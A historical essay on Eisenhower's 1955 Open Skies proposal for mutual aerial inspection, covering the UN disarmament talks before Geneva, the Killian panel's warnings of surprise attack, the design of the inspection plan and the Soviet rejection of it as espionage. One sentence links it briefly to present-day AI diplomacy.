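# Open Skies and the 1955 turn from nuclear disarmament to preventing surprise attack

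## The disarmament talks before the Geneva summit

Open Skies was US President Dwight D. Eisenhower's proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. He made it in Geneva on 21 July 1955, at the first summit between the Soviet Union and the Western powers since the Potsdam conference in 1945. Soviet leaders rejected it as espionage that would leave every weapon in place. Over the next three years, though, much of the negotiation between the two sides shifted from abolishing nuclear weapons to inspection, warning and preventing surprise attack, meaning a first strike launched before the victim can disperse, protect or use its own forces. It is hard to say how far the proposal caused this shift, because parts of the American government had begun to move in that direction before Eisenhower spoke.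 Diplomacy over AI now raises a similar choice between limiting what AI systems can do and letting rivals see what the others are building.

### Disarmament, arms control, inspection, verification

Disarmament means reducing or eliminating weapons. A treaty that obliged the Soviet Union to scrap half its bombers would be disarmament. Arms control is broader and covers any agreed restraint or exchange of information meant to make war less likely or less destructive, such as a promise to announce large troop movements in advance. It may leave every weapon in place. Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths (1965) drew a similar distinction in *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament*, a study for the American government, but admitted to using "arms control" loosely for both. Most people in the 1950s were at least as loose with the terms and usually called both "disarmament".

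Inspection is the observation of a state's forces or facilities with its consent and under agreed rules, such as foreign officers watching what takes off from an airfield. Verification is narrower because it checks compliance with a specific obligation. If a treaty caps an army at 1.5 million men, an official who counts soldiers against that cap is verifying. The officers at the airfield may learn a great deal, but they are verifying only if an agreement limits what may fly from it.

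### The Subcommittee and its plans

The main forum for the talks was a subcommittee of the United Nations Disarmament Commission, where the Soviet delegate faced four Western ones, from the United States, Britain, France and Canada. The General Assembly had asked for the subcommittee in November 1953, hoping that the powers most concerned would make more progress in private than the full Commission had. Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*, count five sessions between May 1954 and September 1957, all held in private. But the delegates knew that the verbatim record would eventually become public, so they had reason to address later readers as well as each other.

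For years the Soviet Union had demanded a ban on nuclear weapons regardless of what happened to armies or what controls existed. In June 1954 Britain and France proposed disarming in stages, with nuclear disarmament linked to cuts in troops and conventional arms. The Soviet Union first rejected the idea, then on 30 September accepted it as a basis for negotiation. In February 1955 the Soviet news agency TASS went back to the old demand and called for the immediate destruction of all nuclear stocks. By mid-March the Soviet delegation had returned to the staged approach.

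"Elimination of nuclear weapons" therefore had a fairly definite sense by the spring of 1955. Under both plans states would stop producing the weapons, give up the ones they had, and use their existing nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Both plans began with a freeze on forces and military spending, and both then reduced conventional forces in two stages. The quarrel was over the order of events and the powers of the inspectors, as the comparison by Clemens and Griffiths makes clear:

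| | Western plan, March–April 1955 | Soviet plan, March 1955 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of armies | Ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million men each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France | A cut of one third for all five |
| End of nuclear weapons | After both stages of conventional cuts | At the start of the second stage |
| Control body | One body, whose powers grow as disarmament proceeds | A temporary body for conventional cuts, then a permanent one for nuclear weapons |
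| Moving to the next stage | Depends on a report from the control body | Follows a fixed timetable of 6 to 12 months per stage |
| Inspectors' access | Whatever installations they need to see to do their duties | Establishments that the parties have specified as subject to control |

China had no seat in the Subcommittee, though both plans set a limit for its army. In April Britain and France proposed a halfway compromise on when the nuclear ban would take effect. The United States and Canada withheld their approval until they knew how Moscow would respond.

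### Talking of elimination while building bombs

The disarmament talks did not slow the arms programmes. The Soviet Union had exploded a hydrogen device in August 1953, the United States had tested hydrogen bombs, and both were building bombers to carry them. Some evidence suggests that the disarmament plans were simply for show. In October 1954 the British diplomat Sir Harold Caccia, speaking for Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden, suggested to the Americans that the West could gain some propaganda advantage by proposing a pause in nuclear testing, with no risk that Moscow would accept. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, approved a recommendation against proposing one.

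The order of stages each side wanted also suited its forces. American officials told reporters in February 1955 that destroying all atomic arms would upset the balance between the American stockpile and the Soviet Union's mass armies, according to a press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. Removing the bombs early would have given the Soviet Union the advantage because its army was larger, while removing them last would have kept the American counterweight in place until the armies had shrunk.

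Eisenhower's private remarks complicate the cynical reading. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 236th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records what he said about disarmament on 10 February. Before nuclear weapons, he said, American industry was so far ahead that no enemy could hope to destroy the country in a war, but the new weapons had ended that safety. He would therefore agree to abolish them at once, even with no cut in conventional forces, if anyone could show him a foolproof system for doing it. He had become convinced that nobody could, so he had returned to linking nuclear and conventional disarmament. He said that disarmament talk had lately reminded him of Carthage, whose citizens gave up their arms on a Roman promise and were then attacked.

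Eisenhower made the remark in private, so it is better evidence of what he wanted than any speech. But it was also easy to say, because he attached a condition that he thought impossible to meet. Dulles challenged him on the condition, arguing that governments would also run very grave risks if they waited for an absolutely foolproof system and took no steps in the meantime.

Evidence about Soviet motives is much thinner. Bloomfield and colleagues, who worked from public statements and could not interview any participants, thought that fear of nuclear war may have given Moscow a real interest in disarmament. They thought it equally possible that Moscow took a conciliatory stand as a tactic to reduce tension with the West and had no intention of accepting serious inspection. They declined to choose between these explanations, and nothing in the negotiating record settles the question.

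### Why nobody could check elimination

No foolproof inspection system existed because a country could hide the fissile material it had already produced. Nuclear weapons require this material, which is either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The plants that make it are large and stay in place, so inspectors can watch them and confirm that production has stopped. Finding existing material is much harder. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, an amount that fits in one hand. Its radiation is weak enough that distance or a shielded container can hide it, and no instrument could search a country for it.

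The remaining method was to estimate how much fissile material a state had ever produced and check whether it handed over that amount. Suppose a state had made one tonne of plutonium and inspectors could estimate the total to within five per cent. The state could keep back fifty kilograms, enough for eight bombs of the Nagasaki type, and inspectors would not detect the shortfall. The advantage of hiding that much would grow as states came closer to complete disarmament. Eight extra bombs would hardly matter among states with hundreds each, but they could decide a war if every other state had given up its own.

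In March 1955, American delegates told the Subcommittee that the difficulty of accounting for past production cast doubt on any guarantee of the complete elimination of nuclear weapons. In July, Eisenhower (1955) conceded to the other leaders in *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* that the United States had found no scientific or other method of inspection that would make certain of their elimination, and that as far as he knew no other country had either. He added that many past proposals were more sweeping than inspection could support.

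### From the Soviet proposal of May to the summit

In March 1955 Eisenhower appointed Harold Stassen, the head of his foreign aid agency, as special assistant for disarmament, with Cabinet rank. In *Statement by the President Announcing the Appointment of Harold Stassen*, Eisenhower assigned him to prepare studies that would become basic American policy once the National Security Council concurred and the president approved them.

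Stassen was still at work when the Soviet delegation put forward a new plan on 10 May. It accepted the Western ceilings on armies, the Western timing for nuclear disarmament and a single control body. It called for an end to nuclear tests in the first stage, which no great power had proposed before, and for control posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to guard against surprise attack. Other parts were harder for the West to accept. The plan allowed only a year for each stage, required all foreign bases to close by the end of 1957, and left violations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government also acknowledged in the plan that a state could evade international control and make nuclear weapons in secret. It therefore concluded that a treaty claiming to authorise inspection of vital industries would create "a false sense of security",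 and that political disputes had to ease first. Clemens and Griffiths see a contradiction, since the same document called for complete nuclear disarmament under controls that might not detect a hidden bomb.

Western delegates were pleased by the Soviet move and a little suspicious of it. Jules Moch of France called it historic, because it repeated earlier Western proposals, but said that it looked "too good to be true". James Wadsworth of the United States was pleased that Moscow had accepted so many Western ideas. That same day, however, the Western powers had invited the Soviet leaders to a summit, and they moved to adjourn the Subcommittee, apparently because the heads of government might change the terms of discussion. The Soviet delegation wanted to continue and prepare an agreement for the leaders to conclude, but the Subcommittee adjourned on 18 May.

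Eight days later Stassen presented his first findings in Washington. The first main point of his plan, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), was that the United States should stop proposing the elimination of nuclear weapons. He suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union level off their means of delivering the weapons and report flights, troop movements and submarine activity in advance, so that an unreported movement would give warning of an attack. The United States would keep its large nuclear force throughout a first phase of five or perhaps ten years. Stassen said this force would make hidden stocks less of a concern, and Washington need not worry much if the Soviets smuggled a few bombs to China.

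Eisenhower said he largely agreed that a ban had little chance of ending the danger. He wanted more attention to controls on aircraft, submarines and missiles. The Council decided only to send the report to the departments for study, with a further report due on 1 July. Still, eight weeks before Eisenhower made his offer at Geneva, his own disarmament adviser had told him to give up the declared aim of the UN talks.

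Eisenhower, Prime Minister Anthony Eden of Britain, Prime Minister Edgar Faure of France, and Premier Nikolai Bulganin of the Soviet Union met in Geneva from 18 to 23 July. Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader who in practice held more power than Bulganin, came with the Soviet delegation. All four governments were concerned about Germany, because West Germany had joined NATO in May and planned an army of 500,000 men.

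Bulganin wanted a security pact for all of Europe to replace both NATO and the new Warsaw Pact. It would include a reunited Germany, presumably as a neutral state. He also brought a revised version of the May plan. One addition would cap the forces of smaller powers at 150,000 to 200,000 men, which Clemens and Griffiths read as aimed at the new West German army. Eden hoped to try out arms limits and inspection in a zone of Central Europe, and Faure favoured controlling military budgets.

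Eisenhower's list was the longest. In *Opening Statement at the Geneva Conference*, Eisenhower (1955) asked for German reunification through free elections, with the new state free to join an alliance. He also asked for self-government in Eastern Europe and freer contact between peoples, and he complained of Soviet support for communist movements abroad. Near the end, he called armaments the overriding problem. He suggested that the four governments might start with dependable ways to inspect each other's military establishments and take up limits on arms afterwards.

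## What Eisenhower proposed, and the surprise attack it was meant to prevent

Eisenhower wanted inspection to come before limits on arms because American officials feared that Soviet bombers carrying hydrogen bombs might destroy the American bomber force on the ground in a single strike, with little or no warning. On 21 July, the fourth day of the summit, he proposed a form of inspection meant to remove that fear.

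### Surprise attack, preventive war and pre-emption

"Surprise attack" describes the timing of an attack, while "preventive war" and "pre-emption" describe the attacker's reasons. A government fights a preventive war when it faces no imminent attack but expects to be weaker in a few years and would rather fight now. It pre-empts when it believes an enemy attack is only days or hours away and tries to strike first. Either would probably open with a surprise attack, since a government that gave notice would lose most of what it hoped to gain. But a government may also attack by surprise for conquest.

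Inspection affects these motives differently. If Soviet leaders had believed in 1958 that waiting would weaken their position, American photographs of their airfields would not have changed their minds, although the photographs might have made an attack harder to prepare in secret. A government tempted to pre-empt believes the other side is already preparing to attack, and a photograph of bombers parked as usual might correct that belief.

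Eisenhower spoke at Geneva of "great surprise attack" but did not define it. An intelligence task force, whose papers survive in a file released as the CIA's *Glossary of Intelligence Terms* (1955), defined it in August as any surprise attack that would endanger the basic strengths and interests of the United States. Its members had in mind a direct assault with everything the Soviet Union possessed, including atomic, biological and chemical weapons, and they excluded border clashes. They classed the president's proposal under "security" rather than disarmament.

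American war plans included a similar attack. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 257th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records that on 4 August Eisenhower agreed that in a war the United States should knock out the Soviet bomber force first. It does not show whether he meant before or after a Soviet attack. Either way, each side's bombers were an obvious first target for the other's bombers.

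### The Killian panel

Surprise attacks had decided battles long before 1945, but a large country could usually survive one. Japan crippled the American battle fleet at Pearl Harbor in 1941, and American shipyards then built a bigger one. Hydrogen bombs made such a recovery doubtful. The largest American test, in March 1954, released about a thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, so one bomber that got through could destroy an airbase or the centre of a large city. The Strategic Air Command, which would have carried out most of any American retaliation, kept its bombers on a limited number of bases. An attacker who destroyed them there by surprise might hope to escape retaliation.

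Eisenhower had raised the technical side of defence with a committee of scientists attached to the Office of Defense Mobilization. The committee set up a Technological Capabilities Panel under James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to MIT, Killian recruited 42 scientists and engineers to study offensive weapons, continental defence and intelligence. They held 307 meetings with defence and intelligence organisations between September 1954 and February 1955, and on 14 February they delivered a 190-page report on the threat of surprise attack.

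The panel warned that the Soviet Union might acquire multimegaton weapons and the means to deliver them before the United States had adequate warning and defence, and before it had made its own strategic forces less vulnerable. American power would then deter much less, and the country would be "in danger of surprise attack and possible defeat". This could happen as early as 1958. Killian later quoted the warning to Eisenhower in *Notes by Killian for Presentation to the President*. A larger American stockpile would not have helped much, because bombs do not deter an enemy that can destroy the aircraft carrying them.

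Killian's panel set out a timetable for these dangers. The United States would have a very great offensive advantage for a while, then lose it during a transition. A period might follow in which neither country could win, because each could get enough bombs through the other's defences. Robert Sprague, a consultant to the panel, told the National Security Council on 4 August that the period of advantage might be over nearer the end of 1958 than 1960. This estimate was plainly a guess about what Soviet industry could do, and the panel members concerned had changed it within six months because Soviet means of delivery, though not Soviet bombs, had improved.

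In *Presentation by McMillan to Eisenhower*, a later analysis for Killian's science committee, McMillan counted only about forty targets whose loss would destroy or neutralise every Strategic Air Command base in the United States, the missile bases and the main air defence installations. He expected the number to grow to about 140 as the Air Force added bases and control centres, which would require an attacker to coordinate many more strikes.

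Much of what Killian's panel recommended needed no Soviet consent. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 241st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records panel member Lee DuBridge saying in March that longer-range bombers should eventually operate from the United States, where they would be safer than overseas. The panel also consistently favoured hardening bases against blast. In the State Department's *Central Intelligence Agency Comments on the Report of the Technological Capabilities Panel*, the CIA accepted the panel's advice to "use the ultimate in science and technology to improve our intelligence take".

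A warning of attack was useful only if someone acted on it in time. Eisenhower worried that an enemy might jam American communications during an attack, and he asked how a warning would still reach the responsible officials. At the August meeting, the Council assigned the Office of Defense Mobilization to examine every technical and personal link between an alarm and a decision. It also asked the Defense Department for a briefing on how exposed the bombers were. When Eisenhower asked how quickly the Nike anti-aircraft missiles could be launched, Sprague said that some were on fifteen-minute alert.

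Eisenhower had also raised the idea of a limit on weapons. At the March briefing he asked the scientists whether the United States should support a pause in nuclear testing, since it was so far ahead in explosive power. He suggested that both sides could perhaps stop at 100 kilotons. If the Soviet Union exploded anything larger, American instruments would detect it and Washington could use the violation against Moscow. Such a cap was much easier to check than the elimination of hidden bombs. But James Fisk, the panel's deputy director, replied that the United States still needed tests to fit its weapons to different military uses. Another member, Marshall Holloway, added that American restraint would not guarantee Soviet restraint.

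At the August meeting, Stassen connected the panel's timetable with disarmament. He said that his own programme ran for ten years and that the United States would like to avoid the second five. He understood the panel to believe that Soviet leaders would be easier to deal with while they knew they were weaker. Eisenhower took this to mean negotiating from strength. If the period of advantage ended in 1958, three years remained to use it. The exchange shows that the president's advisers closely tied any agreement to the date when American bombers might become vulnerable, but it took place two weeks after the Geneva proposal, so it cannot prove that Killian's report produced that proposal.

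### From Quantico to Geneva

Stassen's report of 26 May had included aerial photography as part of inspection, but the Geneva offer came mainly from the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel, a group of outside advisers brought together by Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to the president. The State Department's *Discussions at Washington, New York, and San Francisco on Procedures* lists the economist Walt Rostow as the panel's chairman. The panel met in June and called for "free overflights of aircraft" and the mutual inspection of military installations. In a note to the department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference*, State Department editors treat those recommendations as the origin of Open Skies.

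Rockefeller put his advice into a booklet for Eisenhower, dated 11 July and called *Psychological Strategy at Geneva*. Dulles saw it the next day and was angry. Dulles (1955), in *Memorandum of a Conversation*, says that he glanced through it and found many proposals that departed from State Department policy. He told Rockefeller that the secretary of state was supposed to be the president's principal adviser on foreign affairs, and that although some presidents had relied on private advisers instead, he was not willing to serve that way. Rockefeller was bewildered. He said that he would gladly send his ideas through the State Department but had found no way to do it, and he offered to give up his job if it had no real role.

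Dulles objected to a rival source of advice and to the general drift of the booklet. He did not mention aerial inspection in his own note, though it is easy to read this quarrel as a fight over Open Skies. He also wanted a modest summit, and a dramatic offer to the Soviet Union fit poorly with that plan. On 16 July, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Meeting With the President* (1955), he advised Eisenhower to remind Eden and Faure that the conference was meant to find "approaches" to difficult problems, not to settle matters of substance.

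In Paris, Rockefeller discussed the idea with Stassen; Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Anderson; Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and General Alfred Gruenther, the NATO commander and an old friend of Eisenhower's. All of them supported it, and on 19 July they recommended it to the president by telegram. Radford's and Gruenther's support mattered because a proposal to show American bases to the Soviet Union would have been hard to defend at home if the military had opposed it.

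The group reached Geneva the next day and met Eisenhower and Dulles at the president's villa at six in the evening. Livingston Merchant, the State Department's senior official for Europe, walked in as the meeting began, and his account appears in the State Department's *July 20, 1955*, a guide to that day's documents. He recalled a long discussion about how to present the proposal, in which nobody opposed making it or announcing it the following day. Merchant thought the world would expect the president to cover disarmament as a whole, with the flights as one part of his speech or as a separate statement later in the session. Others wanted a speech about the flights alone. Eisenhower chose a general statement but apparently did not decide that evening whether to include the proposal in it or present it separately.

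Those present agreed to keep the offer secret from the British, the French and the rest of their own delegation, though they could hint at it. The offer went from the Quantico panel to the conference in about six weeks, and from the Paris telegram to the speech in two days. Nobody had yet worked out in detail how the inspections would run.

### The argument of 21 July

Eisenhower began by saying that the United States had disarmed quickly after 1945, become convinced by events abroad that it had gone too far, and then rearmed. He said that a dependable system under which all nations held fewer weapons would be better protection, and that his government was ready to enter one.

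Eisenhower then insisted that no agreement would be sound unless inspection and reporting covered every part of it. He argued that an agreement without adequate inspection on both sides was worse than none because it increased the danger of war. Presumably he was thinking of one state keeping the agreement while its rival secretly broke it.

Applied strictly, this condition ruled out most of what the Subcommittee had been discussing, since Eisenhower conceded that nobody could verify the elimination of nuclear weapons. He also said his government had found no accounting method that could establish what a state really spent on arms, which counted against Faure's plan to control military budgets. He left open the possibility of finding useful checks in both fields.

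He therefore wanted the four governments to study inspection before anything else. Without claiming to know the answers, he asked how effective a system could be if every country had to accept it, whether inspection could give certainty against surprise aggression, and whether inspectors could discover violations soon enough for anyone to respond.

Eisenhower then addressed the Soviet delegation. He said the two countries had so many terrible weapons that they gave rise to fears of surprise attack, and he proposed an immediate arrangement between them. Each would give the other a complete blueprint of its military establishments "from one end of our countries to the other". Each would also provide facilities for the other to photograph its territory from the air, take as many pictures as it chose and carry them home to study. He called this only a beginning, but said it would convince the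 world that the two countries were guarding against a great surprise attack and make a fuller system of inspection and disarmament easier to reach.

The blueprints and the flights depended on each other. A government planning an attack could leave a base out of its blueprints, and photographs alone would show thousands of buildings and runways but not their purpose. With both, an analyst could look for anything that appeared in the photographs but was missing from the blueprints.

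Eisenhower also asked the four governments to instruct their Subcommittee delegates to give priority to inspection and reporting, perhaps by testing methods one at a time. Once a system had proved itself, the United States would reduce its armaments "to the extent that the system will provide assured results". But he had just said that no known system could give assured results about the elimination of nuclear weapons, so on his own terms the United States would keep some until someone invented a system that could.

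Eisenhower required inspection for every agreement, but that does not imply that states should inspect each other when they have agreed to limit nothing. The danger of surprise attack gave them a reason to do so. Inspectors could not find a few kilograms of hidden plutonium, but a bomber force needs long runways, fuel, crews and large aircraft, all hard to hide from a camera. By seeking to guard against surprise attack instead of hidden nuclear material, Eisenhower gave inspectors a task they could perhaps perform. The flights would then be valuable even if disarmament never followed, and the Soviet leaders would object to this.

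As Eisenhower finished, a thunderstorm cut the electricity. "Well, I didn't know I would put out the lights with that", he said, and the delegates laughed. Faure then said that if the peoples of the world had heard the statement, they would agree that 21 July had opened a new course on disarmament. Eden also responded warmly.

A week later Dulles gave the National Security Council a stricter version of the reasoning, recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). He believed that no state would start a nuclear war unless it was certain of escaping destruction in return, and that only a successful surprise attack could offer that certainty. He concluded that a plan that made surprise impossible could prevent nuclear war. This went further than his evidence. The flights might have made surprise more difficult, but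 it is harder to say whether they would have given useful warning. Still, Dulles was now defending Rockefeller's idea as serious policy, and he urged his colleagues not to follow it up "as if it were a propaganda stunt".

### The American plans of 1955 and 1956

Officials started narrowing the offer at the same meeting. Stassen said they should make clear that a complete blueprint of military establishments did not include the designs of nuclear weapons. Eisenhower replied that of course it did not, since the purpose was to end the possibility of massive surprise attack. The distinction was sensible, because a Soviet analyst judging whether American bombers were preparing to attack would need to know where they were, and weapon designs would not help with that.

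Stassen appointed eight task forces to design the inspections, covering the army, navy, air force, atomic energy, industry and power, steel, budgets and finance, and communications. He wanted their work by 15 October and wanted government departments to have a draft during November. The range of subjects suggests that he was already thinking about more than airfields. Data on steel output and military budgets would give little warning of an imminent attack, but would be useful later for checking limits on arms.

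The United States did not wait for the task forces. On 30 August it gave the Subcommittee an outline plan, with a brochure to explain it. Whitmore (1984), in *The Role of Photogrammetry in an "Open Skies" Program*, describes the scheme in a talk he first gave in March 1958, when he was chief topographic engineer of the US Geological Survey. It had three parts:

- **Disclosure.** The two governments would exchange information on the strength and location of their forces according to a schedule, so that each received similar information at the same time. They would begin with less sensitive data.
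- **Inspection.** Each country would fly its own aircraft over the other, with liaison officers from the host country aboard. The host could monitor the flights but not restrict them. Observers on the ground at key locations would report continuously and check the blueprints.
- **Evaluation.** Specialists would study the photographs and reports for signs of mobilisation or of preparations for a surprise attack.

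The designers expected warning to come from any of these parts. A massive attack would require massive preparations, and to hide them an attacker would have to falsify the documents, deceive the ground observers and camouflage the aircraft at the same time.

Whitmore calculated how long it would take to photograph the Soviet Union from the air. In November 1957 an Air Force pilot flew a jet from Los Angeles to New York and back in six hours and 42 minutes, at about 47,000 feet, photographing the ground all the way. From that height a standard mapping camera covered a strip 13.5 miles wide. Allowing for overlap between strips, one aircraft could photograph about 50,000 square miles in a clear day. The Soviet Union covered some 8.5 million square miles, so photographing all of it would take about 170 aircraft-days. Ten aircraft could in principle finish in 17 days of good weather.

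For a general survey, Whitmore's figures support what Dulles had told the National Security Council, that the scheme might need relatively few aircraft. Dulles was answering Senator William Knowland, the Republican leader in the Senate, who imagined hundreds of Soviet planes over the United States dropping nuclear bombs during their "peaceful" flights. A general survey's pictures would be at a scale of 1 to 94,000, so a bomber 50 metres long would measure only about half a millimetre on the film. Whitmore thought these pictures could reveal roads, airfields and construction, and so suggest where to look again. Details such as the building of a missile site required lower flights or longer lenses. He also warned that, contrary to popular belief, enlarging a picture could not reveal an object that the film had not recorded.

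The original offer covered only the territory of the two countries, which left a serious gap for both sides. American bombers could reach the Soviet Union from bases in other countries, and the intelligence task force had noted in August that an attack on the United States or its allies might also involve territory beyond Soviet borders. On 7 October the American delegation proposed extending aerial inspection to other countries, including those with American bases.

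The next American offer, on 21 March 1956, was a trial in one strip of land in each country, 300 miles long and 100 miles wide. Each strip would cover 30,000 square miles, an area equal to about 1/280 of the Soviet Union. On Whitmore's figures, a single aircraft could have photographed it in one clear day. Neither government could have learned from such a strip whether an attack was coming from somewhere else, but the trial could show whether crews, liaison officers and interpreters were able to work together. This was the sort of step-by-step test that Eisenhower had suggested at Geneva. The Americans also offered to exchange technical missions, so that experts could study inspection methods before their governments committed to any.

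Five days later they added a proposal for advance notice of planned movements of armed units through international air or waters or over foreign soil. Stassen had recommended something similar in May 1955. Advance notice lets observers compare what they see with what was announced, and an unannounced flight of bombers is more alarming than one on a published schedule. The Soviet Union accepted none of these proposals.

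### Soviet control posts

In its plan of 10 May 1955, the Soviet government proposed its own safeguard against surprise attack, with inspectors stationed at fixed posts at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields. An army preparing to invade has to bring men, tanks, ammunition and fuel forward, and most of that traffic passes through such places. Inspectors who knew the normal traffic at a junction could notice when military trains began to arrive in unusual numbers.

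At Geneva, Eisenhower told Khrushchev that the inspection posts were impractical because they would need so many inspectors. Khrushchev answered that they were meant to reveal any forward movement of national forces. A week later, Eisenhower told the National Security Council he had concluded that the Russians were preoccupied with land warfare and the movement of large bodies of men. Soviet history makes this plausible, since Germany had massed troops near the frontier for months before invading with about three million men in June 1941. Americans remembered Pearl Harbor, where aircraft had attacked a fleet at anchor on a Sunday morning.

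Eden was also concerned with armies. He proposed joint inspection of the forces facing each other across the line between East and West in Central Europe, which complicates a simple contrast between American and Soviet fears.

| | American plan | Soviet plan | Eden's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Both countries from end to end, later others | Fixed points on transport routes, and airfields | A zone of agreed depth on both sides of the line dividing Europe |
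| Observers | Foreign aircrews, with observers at key places on the ground | Inspectors at control posts | Teams appointed by military commanders |
| Main sign of attack | Bombers and their bases preparing for war | Troops and equipment moving forward | Opposing armies massing near the line |
| Tied to cuts in weapons | Not at first | Yes, as part of a disarmament plan | Not at first |

Each of the two larger plans could also have given some warning of the other danger. Soviet inspectors at airfields might have noticed bombers preparing to leave, and cameras could photograph an army. Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet*, records that after the session Eisenhower told Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, that Zhukov would have given a great many rubles during the war for good aerial photographs of enemy positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed, but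 said that this was true in wartime.

An inspector at a railway junction is there every day but sees almost nothing beyond it, while aircraft can photograph the whole country, though only when they fly and the sky is clear. A limited number of permanent posts makes good sense for detecting an invasion that takes weeks to assemble and needs the railways. Bombers can leave from any suitable runway, even one without a post, and cross the Arctic in hours, so the American planners needed to look everywhere. Their intelligence task force began its list of what to watch with the bases from which aircraft could attack the United States.

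Each method covered the other's weaknesses, so a government worried about both kinds of attack had good reason to want both. Eisenhower told Khrushchev at the buffet on 21 July that he would accept the Soviet inspection plan if the Soviets accepted his, and Khrushchev did not answer. On 11 October Eisenhower repeated the offer to Bulganin in writing. In November, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Foreign Ministers Meetings*, Dulles called a combination of the two plans a decisive first step towards a better international atmosphere. On 16 December the UN General Assembly urged the states concerned to combine the plans by exchanging blueprints, permitting aerial inspection and setting up control posts at strategic centres.

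## Inspection or espionage: the Soviet objection

The General Assembly passed its December resolution by 56 votes to 7. All seven votes against came from the Warsaw Pact, as Clemens and Griffiths note, even though the resolution endorsed the Soviet control posts as well as the American flights. The Soviet Union wanted the text to stress cuts in forces and weapons too. Its leaders had been making that complaint, with some changes of emphasis, since the day of Eisenhower's offer.

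### The answers from Moscow

Bulganin, who chaired the session on 21 July, indicated after Eisenhower spoke that the Soviet Union would study the proposal. At the buffet afterwards, Khrushchev told Eisenhower that he disagreed with Bulganin. Bohlen, the American ambassador in Moscow, described the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev argued that the flights would help neither disarmament nor security, and would merely let the two countries' intelligence services confirm the fragmentary information they already had. He said that the way to lower tension was to reduce armaments, whereas Eisenhower's plan would leave them as they were and even allowed for an increase. Marshal Zhukov said that as a military man he agreed. Eisenhower replied that he was looking for one concrete first step that might dispel fear.

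The American accounts differ on whether Khrushchev accused Eisenhower of bad faith. In Bohlen's account, Khrushchev was frank but polite and said he was convinced that the president was sincere. According to the State Department record, Eisenhower told the National Security Council a week later that Khrushchev had called the offer impractical and primarily a propaganda move. The day after that criticism, Khrushchev had remarked to a group that some people always made proposals they knew the other side would turn down, to gain a propaganda advantage. Eisenhower had looked him in the eye and said, "Take me up on my proposal," and Khrushchev had answered that he did not mean the president. Eisenhower concluded that some of the Soviet delegates took his offer seriously. He was probably too hopeful, since Bulganin had promised only to study it and Khrushchev held more power.

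Bulganin first responded publicly on 4 August, in a speech to the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet legislature. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* (1956), an article by a strong supporter of air power, quotes the main passage. Bulganin doubted that the flights would achieve much, because both countries were so vast that "if desired, one can conceal anything". He also complained that the plan left out forces and bases in other states.

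Bulganin wrote to Eisenhower on 19 September. According to Eisenhower's reply, *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U. S. S. R* (1956), Bulganin agreed that both countries needed safeguards against surprise attack and credited Eisenhower with a sincere wish to solve the problem of inspection. But he doubted that the offer would lead to any reduction in armaments, suggested that inspection should extend to other countries, and raised questions about nuclear weapons. Eisenhower had some reason to make Bulganin's letter sound friendly, because he wanted to keep the exchange going. The New Zealand newspaper The Press, in *Message by Bulganin* (1956), reported more bluntly that Bulganin "threw cold water" on the plan.

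Soviet answers hardened over the autumn and winter, and spokesmen said that the flights would simply identify targets for the American air force. In November, at a conference of foreign ministers, Vyacheslav Molotov said that his government would look favourably on aerial photography as one form of control in the final stage of reducing armaments and prohibiting atomic weapons. Both governments had already admitted that nobody could verify such a prohibition, so neither expected to reach that stage.

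In January 1956 Bulganin proposed a treaty of friendship, and Eisenhower replied that the UN Charter already contained its obligations and that he wanted deeds. Clemens and Griffiths describe Bulganin's answer of 1 February as largely a case for a security pact, with a list of Soviet deeds that included cuts in troops and military spending, the closing of a base at Porkkala in Finland, and the treaty that had restored Austria's independence. Bulganin again declined the flights, but he dropped Molotov's reference to the final stage and wrote that appropriate control, by agreed methods, would be "justified and necessary". Air & Space Forces Magazine prints the word "aerial" in brackets before "control", so he may have meant control in general.

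The Soviet delegation went slightly further in March, when it proposed that states consider aerial photography at "a specified stage" of disarmament, but it did not say which stage. By July its delegate Andrei Gromyko was calling the flights "notorious" and denying that they had anything to do with disarmament or control.

Decades later, Khrushchev's son Sergei offered a different explanation in *The Day We Shot Down the U-2*. He writes that his father feared the West might be tempted to launch a nuclear strike if it learned how weak the Soviet Union was. He also remembers his father bringing home a brochure of American aerial photographs taken from six miles up. The first showed a whole city, and the last showed a man reading a newspaper in a courtyard. The pictures convinced the elder Khrushchev that American planes must stay out of Soviet skies.

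This is a son's recollection, and he may misremember some details. He says that Eisenhower handed over the brochure at Geneva, while the Americans are known to have given the Disarmament Subcommittee one at the end of August. The fear itself is plausible. Killian's panel had judged the United States to be well ahead for the time being, and Soviet leaders presumably knew their own weakness at least as well. They could hardly admit it in public, which might explain why their stated reasons kept changing. But Moscow may simply have become less worried about offending world opinion once it saw that the offer had not caught on.

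### The argument against the flights

Soviet leaders never set out their whole objection in one place, but their statements together make roughly this argument. The Soviet Union kept its military sites secret and the United States mostly did not, so an exchange of photographs would reveal more about the Soviet side and show American bombers where to strike. Meanwhile, the United States would give up no weapons, could build more, and would keep its bases in other countries out of view.

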